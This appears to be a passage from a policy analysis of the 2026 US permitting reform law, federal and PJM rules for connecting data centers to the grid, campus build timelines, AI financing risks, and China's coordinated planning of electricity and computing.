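| What happens if the review is flawed | The court could cancel the permit or halt construction | The agency corrects the review while the permit stays in force |
| Length of nationwide Clean Water Act permits | 5 years | 10 years |
| State refusal to certify a project's effect on water | Allowed on broad grounds | Requires clear and convincing evidence |

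Joule Post calls the 150-day limit on filing suit the sharpest single change. Bookbinder, who opposes the Act, thinks it matters much less, because people who have followed a review can decide within 150 days whether to sue and usually try to file quickly. He thinks the new limits on courts are more important. A judge who finds a review badly flawed can now only send it back to the agency, and the developer can keep building in the meantime. A NEPA violation alone is also not enough for a judge to issue a preliminary injunction, an order that halts work before the trial. Bookbinder expects agencies to put as little effort as possible into reviews once a bad one no longer puts the project at risk.

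Lawsuits were already becoming less of a threat. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the review of an oil railway did not have to consider the effects of drilling for or refining the oil. The court also told judges to defer to agencies on what a review should cover, a rule that the Act writes into law. Bookbinder notes that judges had grown reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA, since agencies usually reach the same decision again. The Breakthrough Institute's cases all predate the ruling, so their average of 3.9 years is a poor guide to how much time the Act will save.

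The changes to NEPA took effect when Trump signed the Act, but the rule on comments applies only to projects whose comment period comes after the signing. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their procedures.

### Water, permits and power lines

The Clean Water Act gives the federal government and the states separate powers over construction. A developer who wants to fill in a protected stream or wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which can approve common kinds of work in advance through nationwide permits. For many federally permitted projects, the state must also certify that its water will stay clean enough. States could block gas pipelines by refusing certification. The new Act makes a refusal harder to justify and gives states nine months to decide on certain gas and transmission projects. The EPA also released a rule the day before the signing to sharply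 limit states' oversight of pipelines, mines and other energy projects, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026).

The Act makes it harder to revoke a permit once an agency has issued it, a protection that grew out of a dispute over offshore wind. Institute for Progress' *How to create real permitting certainty* reports that the Democratic senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich suspended negotiations on permitting because Trump's administration had used the permitting system to block offshore wind projects. They had little reason to speed up approvals that a president could later cancel. The protection also covers fossil fuel projects, so the next Democratic president would find it harder to revoke a gas pipeline's permit.

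Bookbinder calls this provision the bill's biggest problem. In his reading, agencies could never make a project's permits stricter, whatever they later learned about its effects, and would find it nearly impossible to enforce federal environmental law against the project. The same guarantee makes a power plant a safer investment, since its owner needs decades of operation to recover the cost.

The Act's transmission provisions have the widest support. A line that crosses several states may need approval from each, and a state that gets little of the electricity can hold up the whole project. The Act expands federal authority to approve the sites of certain large lines and to oversee how utilities plan them. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) also lists measures to build lines between regions, connect new power sources faster and discourage inefficient spending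 by utilities. St. John's *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (2026) reports that even environmental groups that fought the bill consider the transmission provisions vital to American climate goals. Bookbinder agrees that they are a significant improvement.

The Act's main rule on data centers adds to their costs. Large new data centers must either have a plan to pay for the generation and transmission they require or build their own power supply, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). The rule is meant to keep utilities from passing the cost on to households and small businesses. The cost to developers depends on rules that regulators have yet to write. In *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*, Geman (2026) expects lobbyists to fight over them.

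### From the SPEED Act to the signing

A year earlier, the House had passed the SPEED Act, a narrower bill that dealt with NEPA. Bruce Westerman, a Republican, and Jared Golden, a Democrat, introduced it on July 25, 2025, and the House passed it on December 18, according to *Federal permitting reform in the 119th Congress*, from Rep. Scott Peters's office. The 2026 law kept several of its ideas, including the 150-day limit and a narrower definition of a major federal action. The original version would also have limited the government's power to reverse its approvals. ENR's *Federal Permitting* describes an amendment that affected this protection but did not apply to onshore wind or solar projects.

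In February 2026, members of both parties proposed the FREEDOM Act, which combined enforceable deadlines with protection for projects that already had most of their approvals. Whitehouse and Heinrich then reached a deal with Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and the four introduced their bill on September 30. The Senate attached it to an unrelated House tax bill, H.R. 2347, and passed it on November 19 by 62 votes to 33. The House accepted the Senate's text on December 1 by 249 votes to 176.

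Republicans were in a hurry to pass the bill because Democrats had just won control of both chambers for the following year. Some Democrats wanted to wait and write a better bill. Democrats who supported the bill answered that Trump would not sign a much different one (Geman, 2026, *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*).

### Supporters and opponents

Oil and gas companies, renewable energy developers, manufacturers and many unions all supported the bill. They agreed on little except that permits take too long. The head of the American Clean Power Association, a trade group for renewable energy, said that getting permits for a major project could take two to three years instead of six to eight. In *U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, speaking for itself and its coalition of nearly 1,000 business organizations,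 blames permitting delays and lawsuits for driving up the cost of building. The bill also had the support of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, whose members build many of the projects.

Most large environmental groups opposed the overhaul. The League of Conservation Voters and others feared that weaker laws would make it easier to build gas pipelines and other fossil fuel projects while Trump went on obstructing renewables. The Center for Biological Diversity joined a coalition of 185 groups that objected to data centers in particular. *185 Groups Slam Permitting Bill’s Sweetheart Deal for Data Centers* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) lists air pollution from gas plants, water use and higher electricity bills among their reasons.

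Many tribes opposed the bill because it changed historic preservation law, which requires agencies to consult tribes about projects that could damage places important to them. The senators revised the bill to ease this concern, but several tribal groups still thought the consultation would be too weak. Seventeen Democratic state attorneys general also signed a letter against the bill, citing the authority of states and tribes.

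House Democrats voted against the bill by 165 to 46, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Permitting 'reform' bill likely to accelerate construction of pipelines* (2026). Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the changes to NEPA went much too far, though he agreed the country needed permitting reform. Frank Pallone worried that the government could use the faster process to build an immigration detention center in New Jersey. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, supported the bill.

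### China, AI and electricity bills

Some supporters presented the Act as part of a contest with China. At the signing, Trump said that China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years and the United States only one. One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026) reports that he framed the Act as a way to compete with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the Act mattered for national security as well as the economy.

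Written statements gave more attention to prices and jobs. Speaker Mike Johnson's office's *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026) mentions neither China nor AI. Of two White House statements, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) puts its main selling point, lower energy bills, in the title, and *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026) called the vote a victory for "American workers and families." Officials had an obvious reason to talk about prices, since the war with Iran had made gas more expensive that year. The arguments in the House debate on the SPEED Act were similar. A supporter from Michigan spoke of jobs and lower costs, according to the transcript on govinfo, the government's document archive.

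The lack of emphasis on AI is weak evidence about motives. Data centers had become very unpopular, so a senator who privately held the growth view would have had good reason to talk about electricity bills instead. Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. According to a leaked transcript, opponents were planning to link the bill to data centers within hours of its release. Supporters replied that it would make data centers pay their way, and some denied that it would help data centers at all. Heatmap News rejects both that denial and the idea that the bill was simply a gift to the industry.

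The idea behind the 2026 Act predates the AI boom. In September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senator Joe Manchin withdrew an earlier permitting bill because he lacked the votes. The Act came out of years of such attempts. The boom probably helped it pass by increasing demand for power and making voters angry about their electricity bills.

The rule on data-center costs also shows what Congress put first. A government that expected AI to decide the contest with China might have spread the cost of new power lines across all customers to get data centers built sooner. Congress charged the data centers instead. (This could still help the industry in the long run if it makes voters less hostile.)

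The expected economic gains are ordinary too. The administration predicted $1.5 trillion of new energy investment, and the Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the law could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth. If growth rose from 2% to 2.5%, the economy would double in about 28 years instead of 35. The explosive growth in Davidson's essay would double the economy every couple of years. Even the council's estimate may be too high, since the Associated Press noted that growth had fallen short of the White House's earlier projections for other policies.

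The Act's scope, though, fits the growth view better than that of any of the presidential orders. It covers mines, dams, geothermal plants and public transit as well as data centers and their suppliers. It also has no end date, which matters because in Sytsma's model only a lasting increase in building speed can change whether a lead widens.

The single-system view explains very little of the Act. No provision in its seven titles specifically addresses frontier models or the security of their weights. Aschenbrenner expected AGI in 2027, but agencies will still be rewriting their procedures that spring, and most of the power lines that benefit from the Act will take years to build.

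Trump did not write the law, so how he uses it will be better evidence of his aims than its text. Whitehouse wanted more renewable energy, while the administration had been blocking wind farms, partly on national security grounds. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the Act would make renewables easier to build. If the administration keeps obstructing them, it will be giving up electricity that a country trying to outgrow its rivals would want.

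### How many data centers need a federal permit

No federal agency issues a general permit for data centers. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) explain in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* that the vast majority of data centers are on private land, where developers need approval from state and local authorities. Projects on federal land, such as those at Portsmouth and Paducah, are exceptions.

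The federal permit that developers were most likely to need was the one for filling in streams and wetlands. After a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, the Clean Water Act no longer covered many of these waters. *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) describes Politico's analysis of 95 Army Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. Politico found that at least 26 data centers in sensitive streams and wetlands had used a streamlined permit. Dozens more, in states such as Texas, Utah and West Virginia, were being built without a wetlands permit.

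Near Canton, Ohio, an Amazon-backed data center needed only one federal permit, which the government issued in August 2025 without asking for public comment. Some neighbors learned of the project months later, when construction equipment was already there. In Milam County, Texas, after the EPA told its staff to read the court's ruling even more narrowly, the developers of a site of more than 600 acres for OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank concluded that its wetlands no longer needed a federal permit and withdrew their application. In both cases, federal water permitting was no longer much of an obstacle by the time Congress acted.

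Local opposition is a bigger obstacle. Liu and colleagues cite the monitoring group Data Center Watch, which found that communities blocked or delayed at least 106 data centers, representing about $198 billion of planned investment, in the first half of 2026. In the November elections, voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict data centers, including at least 17 outright bans. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states had also campaigned on pauses or restrictions.

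The Act does little about this. It limits some state powers over water and transmission lines, but leaves zoning and most other decisions about data centers to states and towns. It promises local authorities technical help in assessing proposed projects, which could make their reviews faster or more demanding. Experts expect the Act to speed up the transmission lines that data centers need. But Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club lawyer involved in a challenge to gas plants for Meta's data center in Louisiana, expects no effect on campaigns like his, which rely heavily on state law.

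## Connecting American data centers to the power grid

A data center on private land can often avoid federal permits, but it needs a grid connection unless it generates all its own electricity. Federal regulators have more authority over grid connections than over buildings, and in October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked them to use that authority. In their decisions since then, they have weighed the contest over AI against electricity bills and the rights of states.

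### How a large load joins the grid

The procedure for connecting a data center varies by region. PJM Interconnection, the regional grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, could host as much as 70% of future American data centers, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case. PJM directs the flow of electricity over power lines it doesn't own, plans upgrades and runs the markets where power plants sell electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, oversees PJM's rules and the price of interstate transmission.

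| Step | Who does it | Who regulates it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a site and get zoning approval | Developer | Local and state governments |
| Study the physical connection | Utility that owns the nearby lines | States in the past; FERC claims the part that concerns transmission service |
| Upgrade lines and substations | Utility, with PJM checking the effect on the region | States for location, FERC for transmission rates |
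| Arrange transmission service | Utility, on the data center's behalf | FERC |
| Secure enough power plants | Plant owners, through PJM's markets | FERC for the markets, states for the choice of plants |
| Bill the data center | Utility | State utility commission |

A data center is seldom PJM's customer. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) explains that a utility already taking service from PJM only has to notify PJM of the new load and amend its agreement. A new customer files a request that joins the same queue as proposed power plants. Each utility does most of the engineering under procedures it writes itself. PJM checks local upgrades only for harm to the wider system.

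### Why queues form

Each connection request affects which grid upgrades the next one requires. Suppose a substation can take another 800 megawatts, and two developers each ask for 500. The first campus fits, but the second has to wait for a new transformer. If the first developer drops out, the second no longer needs the transformer, and engineers have to redo their study of its request. The grid operator PJM studies requests in batches to limit this problem, but a developer who misses a batch has to wait for the next. The nuclear company Oklo said that missing one would delay its 750-megawatt project in Virginia by at least 18 months (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*).

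Many requests for grid connections are speculative. A developer who wants one data center may apply to several utilities and build wherever it gets an answer first, so forecasts can count the same data center more than once. PJM's *Planning*, a chapter of its annual report, names double-counting as a risk. One utility, AES Ohio, expects more than 6.3 gigawatts of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak. Preparing for all of that load would be expensive if half the developers never came.

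These mistakes affect other customers because they all share transmission costs. A utility generally divides the cost of local upgrades among the customers in its zone in proportion to their demand at the peak. Suppose customers in a zone with peak demand of 9 gigawatts pay $900 million a year for transmission, and the utility builds upgrades costing another $120 million a year for a 1-gigawatt campus. Once the campus is running, it pays a tenth of the $1,020 million total and the other customers pay $918 million, 2% more than before. If the developer cancels after the utility has built the upgrades, the other customers pay the full $1,020 million, 13% more than before.

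### The Energy Secretary's direction to FERC

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to begin writing rules for large loads (docket RM26-4). In the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), he gave reviving manufacturing and driving AI innovation as his reasons. He acknowledged that FERC had not historically regulated load connections, but argued that connections to interstate lines fell squarely within its jurisdiction.

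Wright could propose a rule and set a deadline of April 30, 2026, but the decision was up to FERC's commissioners. His draft covered loads of 20 megawatts or more. It would have standardized deposits, required engineers to study data centers and power plants together, and made each load pay the full cost of its network upgrades.

State regulators objected to the loss of authority. PJM (2025) told FERC that a uniform federal process would create its own costs and delays, as the process for power plants had, and that these would likely hinder Wright's aim of getting projects to market faster. It also wanted utilities to keep their role in the studies because they own the equipment and know it best.

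On June 18, seven weeks after Wright's deadline, FERC issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates instead of the broader national rule he had asked for. Each operator had 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose better ones, and could ask for up to 90 more days. FERC said that day that faster connections were critical to leading the global AI race and to bringing manufacturing jobs home.

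The orders define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts, connected at more than 69 kilovolts, so they cover big factories as well as data centers. FERC thinks a study should take no more than 60 to 90 days, but in some regions it takes about nine months. Applicants would have to disclose similar requests they had filed elsewhere and meet stricter conditions as the study went on. The utility serving each large load would also sign an agreement, backed by credit, to pay a minimum amount toward the grid, so that other customers would not have to cover the cost if the project were canceled.

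FERC declined to take over the physical connection of loads. *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (Van Ness Feldman, 2026) explains that the commission claimed exclusive authority over transmission service, the studies for it and the cost of the resulting upgrades, but left retail rates and the siting of data centers to the states. FERC also left Wright's docket open, so it could still write rules for the Southeast and other areas without a regional grid operator. Sorg and Paullin (2026) judged in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that the orders stopped short of what the administration wanted.

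Consumer advocates from five states had the opposite complaint, arguing that the PJM order failed to settle who pays for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC's answer relies heavily on the states, which set the retail rates that determine whether households or data centers ultimately pay.

### PJM's attempts to connect data centers faster

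PJM expects up to 30 gigawatts of new data center demand between 2025 and 2030, in a region whose record summer peak is 165 gigawatts. The region has too few new power plants as well as too few power lines. In November 2025, its independent market monitor asked FERC to let PJM connect large data centers only when it could serve them reliably. OPSI (2025), the regional organization of state regulators, opposed the request, arguing that it would conflict with rates and terms that states had already approved. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the request because it was handling the same issues in other cases.

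PJM then tried two other remedies. One was a backstop auction, a special purchase of power-plant capacity to fill the gap left by its ordinary auctions. In September 2026, FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM delayed the auction (Howland 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The other remedy would have let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to lose power first when the grid was short. According to Power Magazine, the rule would have covered loads of at least 50 megawatts entering service after June 1, 2027.

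FERC rejected most of the second plan in October. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. FERC sided with the states over jurisdiction even though the plan offered a quick way to connect more data centers and the agency had invoked the AI race four months earlier. The decision counts against the view that Washington puts that race first.

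On November 16, PJM proposed to study power plants and large loads together and finish in one year instead of two. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) says the change would remove duplicate studies and require money earlier to drive out speculative projects. The trade association for large corporate electricity buyers disagrees about the effect. Its transmission policy director, Miller (2026), predicts in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that one enormous queue would slow both data centers and power plants. A single queue would make the study results of more projects depend on one another, so a few large withdrawals could change more of those results. FERC has not yet ruled on the proposal.

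### How long a one-gigawatt campus takes

The table gives rough durations for a campus on private land in PJM's region. Most are at the slow end of published ranges.

| Step | Years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land, local permits and construction | 3 | Upper end of the IEA's range |
| Federal review of the site | 1 | Assumption |
| Grid study | 2 | PJM's timetable before its November plan |
| Large transformers | 4 | IEA's upper estimate in 2025 |
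| New transmission line, if needed | 8 | IEA's upper estimate for advanced economies in 2025 |
| Gas turbines, if the campus has its own plant | 7 | Longest waits that S&P Global reported in 2025 |

Many of these delays overlap, so adding them up overstates the total wait. The developer can build while the utility studies the connection, and the campus opens when the slower side is ready. In the basic case, the site takes four years, with one year of federal review and then three of work. The grid connection takes six, with a two-year study and then a four-year wait for transformers. The campus therefore opens after six years, and would still take six without the federal review.

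| Situation | Years to opening | Without the federal review |
|---|---|---|
| Utility orders transformers after a two-year study | 6 | 6 |
| Same, with a one-year study | 5 | 5 |
| Same, with a 90-day study | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Utility orders transformers at the start | 4 | 4 |
| Campus waits for its own gas turbines | 7 | 7 |
| Equipment and grid capacity already available | 4 | 3 |
| New line takes 8 years after the study, including the federal review | 10 | 9 |

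The longest step is getting a new power line if the campus needs one, and getting turbines or transformers if it doesn't. Cutting a year from federal review saves time in only two of the seven cases. It shortens the total by a quarter for a developer who has already secured everything else, and by a tenth for a campus waiting for a new line. The new permitting Act's powers over transmission are therefore likely to matter more to data centers than its faster environmental reviews.

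Ordering transformers early saves two years, more than PJM's new study process would. But the buyer has to pay for them before knowing whether the data center can connect to the grid. If it can't, a utility that bought the transformers may have to charge its other customers for them. Large technology companies can take that risk more easily than utilities.

These timelines fit the growth view better than the single-system view. A developer starting in December 2026 would open the basic campus at the end of 2032, long after Aschenbrenner expected the contest over AGI to begin. Six years is also longer than the 5.5 years at the top of Sytsma's range for building a data center. If American projects regularly take that long, US hardware in the model would respond more slowly to income than Sytsma assumed, and a rival that built faster would have an advantage.

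### Ways around the queue

A campus with its own gas plant can open without a full grid connection if it can get the turbines. Such plants need spare capacity. Based on the IEA's estimate of how much, a one-gigawatt data center requires 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generation. Even with its own gas plants, the Paducah campus will take about five years from the choice of developers to completion.

On-site power also used to lower a large customer's share of transmission charges in PJM's region. The customer could subtract the output of its own generators from its demand, even though it relied on the grid for backup. FERC has accepted a 50-megawatt threshold that limits this practice, according to National Law Review.

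Regional operators have also created faster processes for connecting power plants that serve a particular data center. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains, offers 90-day studies for large loads paired with designated power plants. It requires the plant to be within two substations of the load, because a plant that close puts less strain on distant lines. The Midcontinent operator planned a fast track for plants that would sit beside large loads and send no power to the wider grid, as Climate Solutions Law (2026) reported. PJM's fast track, which FERC approved in June, takes up to ten power plants a year, according to Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026).

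A data center can also connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is short of supply. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) now offers large power users interruptible service for up to seven years while they wait for upgrades or new power plants. Interruptions need not be frequent, because grids are built for a few peak hours and have spare capacity the rest of the year.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University, estimates that the American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum annual consumption, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1%. At 0.25%, a one-gigawatt campus would give up about 22 gigawatt-hours a year, the same as shutting down completely for 22 hours. The estimate compares demand with the capacity that regional systems already have for their peaks. It doesn't establish that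 the local lines at any given site could carry the extra power, so the practical gain is probably smaller.

Trials suggest that AI data centers can temporarily cut their power use. In Phoenix in 2025, the company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 chips by 25% for three hours when demand was high, by slowing or rescheduling less urgent work. If all 30 gigawatts of the data centers PJM expects by 2030 could do the same, they would need 7.5 gigawatts less at the peak, which is more than the 6.8 gigawatts PJM first planned to buy in its backstop auction. However, this projection extrapolates from only 256 chips, and a company training a frontier model might refuse to slow down.

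Batteries let a data center draw less power from the grid without slowing its chips. A one-gigawatt campus would need 750 megawatt-hours of storage to cover a 25% cut for three hours. A shortage lasting several days would require far more, so batteries work better for brief peaks than as a replacement for a power plant.

### Bills, bans and the 2026 elections

Connecting data centers quickly is expensive for other customers, which makes it a political issue. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of new load in northern Virginia's utility zone, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. In January 2026, the governors of all 13 PJM states met White House officials and issued a joint statement on the region's power supply. They wanted new power plants to have price certainty for 15 years. They also wanted the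 cost of backstop capacity to fall on utilities and suppliers serving new data centers that had neither found their own power nor agreed to cut demand.

The governors also asked PJM to extend limits on capacity prices for two more auctions, and FERC approved the extension in April. Price limits protect households but make it less profitable to build the plants that would end the shortage. A government that cared only about rapid growth would probably let prices rise or pay for the plants itself.

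Local bans can stop a project before any utility studies it. The restrictions that voters approved in November will make sites harder to find, and some of the new governors campaigned for more restrictions. Governors appoint utility commissioners in many states, so the elections could affect connection terms as well as zoning. White & Case reported that David LaCerte, one of FERC's five commissioners, urged states to act quickly and warned in June that the agency would use more of its authority over transmission if forced to. Doing so would put the federal government in open conflict with voters over an unpopular industry.

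### Borrowed money and the charge of overbuilding

Financing became a more visible limit in the fall of 2026. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), investors worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction.

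Later that month, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion in bonds that year. The bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which could allow trouble in one part to spread to others. A company that depends on bond markets may have to stop building when lenders lose confidence, even if it has a permit and a grid connection.

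Utilities in PJM's region also lowered their estimates of large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies then calculated that the backstop purchase could be as small as 630 megawatts, 91% below the original target. Howland (2026) reported the figure in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* two days before the stock market fell. The reduction supports the accusation that developers had inflated demand, and customers would have paid for much of the unneeded capacity. But it doesn't show that demand has peaked. In August, PJM still thought data center demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

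Supporters of the growth view can reply that a country seeking a strategic lead should accept some idle capacity, because a power shortage that delays the leader by several years could do permanent damage, while a surplus only wastes money. This is a good argument for building power plants and lines. Japan's $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants in Ohio works out at about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, and Buckeye's figures imply another $1.2 billion for transmission. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion. At those prices, spare power costs little compared with the data centers that a shortage would leave idle, and it can serve factories for decades if the data centers are never built.

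The argument is much weaker for the chips, which account for most of a data center's cost and lose their value within a few years as better ones appear. In Sytsma's model, a data center adds nothing to the lead until people find uses for it, and by then its chips may be obsolete. A country that wanted insurance would do better to overbuild its grid and buy chips only as demand requires.

American policy has mostly declined to pay for power capacity that might sit idle. FERC wants data centers to guarantee the cost of their grid upgrades, Congress has told them to pay for their own power, and PJM is reducing its purchase of power as demand forecasts fall. These are sensible ways to protect customers if the demand doesn't arrive, but they are hard to reconcile with a belief that lasting dominance in AI easily justifies the cost of idle power plants.

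## China's joint planning of electricity and computing

American regulators are reluctant to make customers pay for power plants that might sit idle. China already has many underused plants, and its planners have spent years looking for buyers for their electricity. Since 2025, they have treated data centers as a promising source of demand and begun to plan computing and electricity together. It is therefore hard to tell whether the government is building power plants to support AI or promoting AI to use spare generating capacity.

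### Electricity supply in the two countries

China generated more than twice as much electricity as the United States in 2025. The Chinese figures in the table come from the National Bureau of Statistics' annual bulletin, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026). The US figures, which include rooftop solar, come from *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States*, by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

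| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | 10,575 TWh | 4,522 TWh |
| Change from 2024 | Generation up about 480 TWh | Sales up 83 TWh |
| Capacity at the end of 2025 | 3,891 GW | 1,340 GW |

China's increase that year was about equal to the electricity used by all the world's data centers. In January 2026, the EIA forecast that American power companies would increase their output by only 163 terawatt-hours over two years.

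China's generating capacity grew by about 540 gigawatts in 2025, equal to two-fifths of total US capacity. Wind and solar made up more than 430 gigawatts of that, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Construction then slowed a little, and at the end of October 2026 China had 4,160 gigawatts, about 410 more than a year earlier, according to official figures in the newspaper National Business Daily's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026).

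Generating capacity overstates China's advantage, because many of its plants run only part of the time. In the first ten months of 2026, the average Chinese plant produced as much as it would have in 2,406 hours at full power, or about a third of the period. That was 214 hours less than a year earlier. Some of the decline comes from the growing share of wind and solar, which depend on the weather. But thermal plants, most of which burn coal, also have room to produce more. Their capacity rose by 6.3% in 2025 while their output fell by 0.7%, and they produced a little under half of what they could have. If the thermal plants China had at the end of 2025 ran at 55% of capacity for a year, they would supply about 1,100 terawatt-hours more than thermal plants did in 2025.

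Using the spare capacity of China's coal plants would mean burning much more coal, which conflicts with the country's climate targets. Even if the plants could generate more over a full year, they may already be running near full capacity on a windless winter evening.

### East Data, West Computing

Much of China's wind and solar power is in the north and west, far from the large coastal cities where demand for computing is highest. The East Data, West Computing program tries to persuade data centers to move west, an alternative to building power lines to carry the electricity east. Officials chose the program's locations in 2021 and launched it early in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

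The program has eight national hubs. Three serve the most crowded parts of the east: the Beijing region, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Guangdong coast near Hong Kong. A fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing in the southwest. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity are cheaper. Within these hubs, planners designated ten clusters where most of the data centers would be built. *The AI+ energy action plan*, from the newsletter chinapolicy, describes a plan in which storage, background processing and offline analysis could move west while services that need a fast response stayed near their users.

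New data centers at the hubs must get 80% of their power from renewable sources, up from 50% in 2021, according to chinapolicy. Older sites fall short of this. A large computing park in Zhongwei, a desert city in Ningxia, got just over 65% of its electricity from green sources by 2025, according to Zhao, Fan and Han's Caixin article *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*.

A data center 1,000 kilometers away adds at least 5 milliseconds of delay in each direction, because a signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 300 kilometers from Beijing, has a delay of 4.2 milliseconds. By the end of 2025, the delay between every province and the eight hubs was below 20 milliseconds, according to a government briefing reported by the news site China.com.cn in *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot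 to write an answer would not notice delays this short, but they might affect a machine that has to react instantly.

People in the industry told both chinapolicy and Zhao and colleagues that inference mostly has to stay in the east. The cost of moving data may be as big an obstacle as the delay, since paying for long-distance bandwidth can cancel out everything a company saves on electricity. Training can tolerate delay, but an executive at a large computing provider said that sending the data for a real training run across the country might take months, so companies sometimes transport hard drives instead.

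Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centers worldwide, estimates that putting a one-gigawatt data center in a cheap region instead of a developed coastal one can save about 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year on electricity. Running at full power all year, the center would use 8.76 terawatt-hours, so the saving would be 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour. That is more than the whole price of green power in Inner Mongolia, so his estimate is probably near the upper limit. The savings are small compared with the $50 billion to $60 billion that Nvidia's chief executive gave as the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center. If the chips last five years, cheap power would save less than a tenth of their yearly cost. A company choosing between cheap electricity and better chips would usually gain more from the chips.

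### Computing as an electricity load

China's data centers used 170 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 according to chinapolicy, or 196 according to Zhao and colleagues. These estimates equal 1.6% and 1.9% of the country's total consumption, which S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026) puts at 10,368 terawatt-hours. Forecasts for 2030 vary more. A government research academy expects 500 terawatt-hours, or 700 if AI grows explosively, while the head of the National Energy Administration expects 800.

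The forecast of 800 terawatt-hours for China is hard to reconcile with the IEA's projection of about 1,000 for the whole world. The remaining 200 for all other countries is less than White House economists expect American data centers alone to use in 2028. Even if the higher Chinese forecast is right, demand would rise by an average of about 125 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of the increase in China's total generation in 2025. The country as a whole is therefore unlikely to run short of electricity for AI, though particular cities might.

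Chinese policy on planning electricity and computing together changed in less than a year. In 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, and the National Energy Administration issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy*. These "opinions", which set the direction for lower levels of government, apply the national AI Plus program to energy. They called for at least five specialized AI models in use in industries such as coal, oil and power grids, and at least ten demonstration projects, by 2027. The goals for 2027 and 2030 included coordination between computing and electricity, but the opinions were mostly about using AI to run the energy system. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated them, notes that they do not address how to meet AI's own growing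 energy demand.

In March 2026, the Chinese prime minister's annual report to the legislature called for coordinated planning of computing and electricity. In May, the NDRC and three other agencies issued an action plan to give AI a secure, green and economical energy supply by 2027. The plan's pilot projects will pair AI data centers of around one gigawatt with their own power systems.

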